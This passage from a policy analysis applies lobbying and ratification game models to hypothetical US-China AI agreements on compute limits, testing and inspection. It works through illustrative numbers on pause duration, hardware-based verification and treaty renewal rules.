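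## Applying the models to limits on compute, testing and oversight

No published formal model appears to combine lobbying, ratification and an agreement on AI. Most formal work on AI agreements treats each country as a single player that chooses between racing and restraint. For instance, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of decisions by the United States and China.

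The closest match to these models is *AI regulation*, by Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold. In their game, companies exploit differences between countries' rules and can share the profits with jurisdictions that keep their rules loose. Technological rivalry can also push governments to adopt policies meant to put their own country ahead. However, no legislature votes on an agreement in the game. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies how developers respond to minimum safety rules and takes the rules as given.

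*GPS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulation of whether politicians will adopt an AI measure. Each simulated politician weighs reelection, party, the economy, national security and safety, and safety usually doesn't count the most. Measures tend to pass when voters care about them and they cost industry little, which would favor rules on deepfakes over limits on compute. The simulation was correct in all eight of its fictional test cases, but its designers had built the right answers into those cases.

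One can still apply the ratification models to AI, but only by inventing figures for what companies and campaign groups would gain or lose, because nobody has estimated them.

### Who would gain and lose

The table sets out a plausible reading of three kinds of agreement between the United States and China.

| | Compute limit | Shared testing before release | Reporting with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
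| Likely supporters | Campaign groups, perhaps some developers | Campaign groups, developers that already test thoroughly | Campaign groups, developers that fear secret rivals |
| Likely opponents | Chipmakers, cloud companies, most developers | Developers that test little or release quickly | Developers with trade secrets, security agencies |
| US ratifier | Two thirds of the Senate, probably with a new law | Senate or both houses if binding on companies | Senate or both houses if binding on companies |
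| Status quo | No international limit | Voluntary tests in the United States, some registration and testing rules in China | Mostly companies' own figures |
| Closest kind of standard | Process | Product or process, depending on its scope | Process |

A compute limit restricts how developers build models on a country's own territory, so it is mainly a process standard. American and Chinese developers would each like a limit on their competitors in the other country but not on themselves. But a company that sells chips in many countries loses sales wherever a limit applies, so chipmakers' interests align across borders, as toymakers' do when governments negotiate a product standard. Export controls weaken this alignment, because a US chipmaker that cannot sell its best chips in China loses less from a Chinese limit.

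Shared testing is a product standard if it covers every model on sale in a country, wherever the developer is based, and a process standard if each country tests only its own developers. Producers who lobby together on a product standard tend to loosen it, so a joint testing regime could end up with easier tests than either country would have chosen alone.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme that would combine the two kinds of standard. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Developers in a country that stayed out would then lose customers abroad. This would give them a reason to lobby for joining that they would not have under an ordinary process agreement.

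Inspection threatens companies' secrecy rather than their output, and governments also worry about secrecy. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. Some of the opposition to inspection would therefore come from the governments that have to sign the agreement.

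Some of these costs may be hard to see when the ratifier votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, leaves out many details, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the inspecting agency. Leaving out details may make the treaty easier to ratify, but it moves some of the lobbying to a later stage.

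### A hypothetical compute limit

Suppose that in each of two countries, supporters of a compute limit have 10 at stake and opponents have 90. The supporters' figure is small because it includes only organized groups. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but the models count people who do not lobby only through national welfare.

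In the parallel contest, supporters' share of the total stakes determines the odds, so each country's chance of ratifying is

ρ = 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.1

Both countries must ratify, so the adoption probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. There is very little lobbying because each side multiplies its stake by the 10% chance that the other country will ratify. In each country, opponents spend only 0.81 and supporters 0.09. The near-absence of recorded lobbying on AI treaties in 2026 fits this case, but it could also mean that companies had not yet thought about a treaty.

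Now suppose that both governments have become convinced that unlimited development is dangerous, and that this conviction, baΔW, is worth 22.5 in lobbying terms. This is more than enough to replace the supporters' small effort, so they stop spending and only opponents pay:

ρ = √(22.5 / 90) = 0.5

The adoption probability rises from 1% to 25%. Opponents now spend 11.25 in each country, about 14 times as much as before, because the agreement now has a real chance of being adopted. A sudden increase in lobbying against a compute limit could therefore mean that its prospects have improved.

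An agreement on testing with 50 at stake on each side would also have a 50% chance of approval in each country, and a 25% chance of adoption, even if the governments had no conviction about it.

These results depend on how many organizations share the stakes. A handful of American companies carry out most of the largest training runs, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* lists six comparable companies in China. If three opposing companies each had 30 at stake, ten supporting groups each had 1, and everyone lobbied alone, the chance of ratification would be 1/31, or about 3%. The supporters would have much more to gain from joining forces.

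### Whether modest government concern matters

The additive-shock model adds government conviction to the supporters' stake, and it gives a different estimate of how much that conviction matters. In the next table, the scale of the shock is 36.4, chosen so that the compute limit starts at 10% in both models. The table also uses b = 1 and treats the partner country as certain to ratify.

| Government's conviction, aΔW | Compute limit, contest | Compute limit, additive shock | Testing, contest | Testing, additive shock |
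|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 11% | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 33% | 13% | 50% | 57% |
| 22.5 | 50% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

For testing, modest concern has no effect in the contest model but helps in the additive-shock model. For the compute limit, it helps greatly in the contest model but hardly at all in the additive-shock model.

The difference comes from how much of supporters' own spending the government's conviction replaces. In the contest, supporters of testing would have spent 12.5, so any conviction up to 12.5 just saves them money. Supporters of the compute limit would have spent only 0.9, so almost all of the conviction adds to their side's total. In the additive-shock model, opponents of the compute limit are ahead by 80, and a conviction of 10 closes only an eighth of that gap.

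The choice of model matters for anyone deciding how to get a compute limit ratified. In the contest model, a conviction of 22.5 raises the chance of ratification to 50%, while paying opponents 22.5 in compensation raises it only to 13%. In the additive-shock model, either would raise it to 17%. There are no votes on AI agreements to test the two models against. The contest result also depends on b, whose value is unknown.

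### How long a pause can last

The most detailed model of an AI agreement has no lobbies or legislatures. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two governments that agree to stop improving their most advanced AI while continuing safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. Either could secretly resume development, so the agreement needs monitoring.

If the leader stopped advancing, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Catching up is slow because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. The leader would have the same 12 months to detect a secret advance and respond to it.

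That window shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved.

In the example, each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If the other does respond, the race resumes and both get 1.0. Suppose inspectors find a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. Over a window of w months, they find it with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

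m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring costs each government 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The rate m therefore cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Together, these two conditions require a window of at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9 of the pause. The two governments can sustain the agreement until then, but afterwards the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth to them.

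With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a rational government, a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time. Governments that wanted a lower risk would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would become unaffordable sooner.

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If the follower had to match the leader's safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost. The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario from which Gan takes the pace of AI progress. With that scenario's risks, a race would at first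 be so dangerous that the leader would not restart it even after catching the follower cheating. Under those risks, cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan notes that the model does not solve for the behavior of companies and governments together. To add lobbying in a simple way, suppose contributions from AI companies make racing worth 0.1 more to each government, whether or not the other races. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.4, and the required window rises to 8.7 months. Interpolation between Gan's figures puts the last date at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. Lobbying worth a fifteenth of the gain from cooperation would therefore make the last date about seven months earlier.

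### What a ratification delay would do

In Gan's model, the agreement takes effect as soon as both governments accept it. If it also had to be ratified, the effect of a delay would depend on whether the countries stop when they sign or only when the agreement enters into force.

If they stop at signature, ratification uses up part of the 18.9 months. For the 12 US trade agreements that Cole and colleagues list, the median time from signature to approval by Congress was about 14 months, which would leave about five months of supportable cooperation. Four of the 12 took longer than 18.9 months, as did the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention. Governments facing an urgent danger might move faster, and Congress approved the agreement with Morocco in about five weeks.

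A more basic problem with stopping at signature is that, if inspections begin only when the agreement enters into force, nobody monitors the countries until then. In Gan's game without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Negotiators would therefore need inspections to start provisionally at signature, which some legislatures might resist as a way of bypassing ratification.

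If the countries keep developing AI until the agreement enters into force, the delay does not directly use up the 18.9 months. But in Gan's scenario, developers working at full speed need only 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A 14-month delay would therefore leave only a few months for a pause to prevent the most dangerous steps, and an 18-month delay would leave none. Under Gan's inputs, the leader's development would also have carried about a 29% risk of catastrophe by month 15. The 18.9 months would need recalculating too, because the pause would start with more capable AI and more chips.

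Delay could also change the vote. If companies built enough data centers during the delay to double opponents' stakes from 90 to 180, the chance of ratification at a government conviction of 22.5 would fall from 50% to 35%. A serious AI incident during the delay could raise the chance of ratification by increasing the government's conviction.

Adding ratification to Gan's model looks feasible. One would let the starting date depend on the approval process and multiply the value of signing by the probability of adoption. The difficulty is that a government's behavior before ratification would affect whether the other country ratifies.

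### Verification by hardware

Better monitoring could extend an agreement's life, and some researchers want to build it into AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with a secure processor that could prove how someone had used the chip or block forbidden uses. They ask when two countries with such chips would keep to an agreement.

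They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, both worth 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first country to cheat would win if no catastrophe occurred. The agreement is stable if

V × (1 − p) × q < 1

With V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep q well below that, because the other country would soon join the race. But if the value of winning, V, were 2, the threshold would be 56%, and even a fairly small head start could make cheating worthwhile.

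They compare chips that only report violations with chips that prevent them. Under a reporting system, both countries keep computing power they could redirect immediately, so a violation could set off a sudden race, but neither would have much of a lead. A system that blocks forbidden uses prevents most violations. But if one country found a way around it, the other's chips would still be locked, and the cheater could gain a large lead. Stronger enforcement could therefore make an agreement less stable.

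They give defeat no value, which probably makes cooperation look too stable. As they acknowledge, a government would rather lose to a rival state than lose control to AI. Giving defeat some value makes racing more attractive.

The same condition applies to a country's decision to join, where q is its chance of winning without an agreement. Assuming V is still 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive to the leader.

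This model can represent lobbying as contributions that a government gives up by cooperating. If keeping to the agreement meant giving up contributions worth 0.1, the limit on q would fall from 74% to 67%. But this covers only lobbying to break an agreement already in force. The model has no ratifier, and it depends on chips that do not yet exist.

### How an agreement would end

Companies deciding how hard to fight a compute limit would want to know how long it will last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when such a limit should be relaxed or lifted, and finds that earlier arms control and environmental treaties offer little guidance. The treaties surveyed mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave, and none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

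Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a major AI data center. The exit option is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

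Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions, whether or not this makes AI safer, and expects other groups to try to keep the limit after it is no longer needed. With a fixed end date, everyone would also know when to try to influence renewal, so the two-stage models would need a third stage.

A shorter term does not necessarily make ratification easier. Suppose opponents would lose 10 a year under a limit, so that cutting its term from nine years to five reduces their stake from 90 to 50. If supporters' stake shrinks in the same proportion, from 10 to about 5.6, the chance of ratification in the contest stays at 10%. The shorter term helps if governments think most of the benefit comes early, while safety research catches up. If governments' conviction stayed at 22.5, the chance would rise from 50% to 67%.

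The rule for renewal could matter as much as the term. Suppose two countries each have an independent 50% chance of wanting to keep the limit after five years. The limit has a 25% chance of surviving if both must agree to extend it, and a 75% chance if it continues unless both agree to end it. Opponents would fight harder against ratifying an agreement with the second rule, because they would expect it to last longer.

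Hardware could produce a more extreme default. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that stop working unless member governments approve regular updates to the chips' rules. Companies that disliked the rules would have to lobby for some update. But any government that could block updates could also threaten to shut down everyone's chips, so Aarne and Petrie consider keeping the existing rules in force during a disagreement.

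The notice period also conflicts with Gan's result. If a country had to wait four months before responding to a secret advance, the required window would grow from 6.89 to 10.89 months, and countries could sustain cooperation only until about month 4 of the pause. An agreement could avoid this by letting a country restart at once if the other country cheats and requiring notice only when it leaves for other reasons.

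Finke assumes that China and all the NATO countries sign, 33 in total. If each has an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the agreement would take effect 3% of the time when all of them must ratify, but 81% of the time when only the United States and China must.

### Companies that favor limits or lobby in several countries

Not all developers belong on the opponents' side. Finke notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, though they worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A company could want a limit that also binds its competitors but oppose one that binds only itself.

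The contest model can represent this by moving the company's stake to the other side. If a developer that accounted for 20 of the opponents' 90 would instead gain 20, the supporters' stake rises to 30 and the opponents' falls to 70. Each country's chance of ratifying rises to 30%, and the adoption probability rises from 1% to 9%. It is harder to find out which side a company is on, because it might praise a slowdown in public and lobby against every specific text.

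The model needs another change to account for companies that operate in several countries. If opponents in both countries acted as one group with 180 at stake, while supporters remained divided, each country's chance of ratifying would fall to 10/190, or about 5%. This seems more relevant to an agreement between the United States and the EU than to one between the United States and China, where American companies have less political access.

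### Security motives and the rival's compliance

Governments may care more about military advantage than about company profits. A government that expects to win the race can oppose an agreement, which gives opponents the head start in the lobbying contest. If each side has 50 at stake in a testing agreement, a head start of 22.5 for opponents would lower the chance of ratification from 50% to 33%.

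This covers the vote on an agreement but not the negotiation. In the trade models, an agreement can benefit both countries. If two governments cared only about which of them was ahead, no terms would satisfy both, because one's gain would be the other's loss. They would have something to negotiate about only if they also faced a shared danger.

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would affect both. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they are less worried, both may race, the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it, or each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The model leaves out domestic politics, but its result depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be, and lobbies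 can try to change that belief.

When a government wants a pause only if its rival also pauses, the value of ratifying depends on the chance of compliance. Suppose the government's conviction would be worth 40 if the rival complied and −30 if it cheated. With a 75% chance of compliance, the average is

0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 30 = 22.5

This is the conviction in the compute example, which gave a 50% chance of ratification. If the chance of compliance were 50%, the average would be 5 and the chance of ratification would be 24%. If compliance were certain, the chance of ratification would be 67%. Better verification can therefore help an agreement pass even if the terms and the lobbies stay the same, although intrusive inspections might increase opposition.

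The ratification models can account for this uncertainty if they are given a probability of compliance, which Gan's model or Aarne and Petrie's could supply. The trade models cannot supply it on their own, because most of them assume that countries carry out an agreement once it takes effect.

### China's approval process

The contest model does not describe China well. It assumes that opposing groups can openly spend money to change a legislature's decision, whereas the Chinese leadership largely settles the matter before formal approval. Companies and ministries may still influence the leaders, but nothing suggests that their influence follows the contest formula.

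A simple repair is to treat China's chance of approving a signed agreement as fixed. If that chance were 90% and the US chance for a testing agreement were 50%, the adoption probability would be 45% instead of 25%. US lobbies would spend 22.5 instead of 12.5, because the US vote would be more likely to decide the outcome. This repair does not address whether China would sign.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test AI models, authority over national security, and access to top leaders. Either government could ratify an agreement on testing and still be unable to carry it out, and none of the ratification models covers that failure.

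### Accords that need no ratification

Many of the AI accords of 2026 required no legislative vote, but the contest model may still apply to them. Cole and colleagues show that their formulas also describe lobbying during negotiations when ratification is certain. In that version, ρ is the chance that a country's negotiators make enough good-faith effort to finish the deal, and the talks succeed only if both countries make that effort.

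This model works if the lobbies already share an expectation of the final terms. It could apply to talks on common tests once the governments had published an outline. It fits the US-China incident channel poorly, because companies had little to gain or lose from it. It also cannot explain voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, because the companies themselves signed them.

Negotiators can also avoid a fight over ratification by leaving out the provisions that would cause one. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* points out that the AI convention exempts national security and gives the private sector a way to avoid its obligations. This resembles Buzard's model, in which executives soften a text until opponents have no reason to lobby, although security agencies may have mattered as much as companies in the case of the AI convention.

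Cole and colleagues suggest that their model could also apply to arms control agreements such as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But as Finke notes, no country with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty, so there has been no lobbying contest over ratification in the countries whose participation matters most. Likewise, if neither the United States nor China signed a ban on superintelligence, there would be no such contest in either country.
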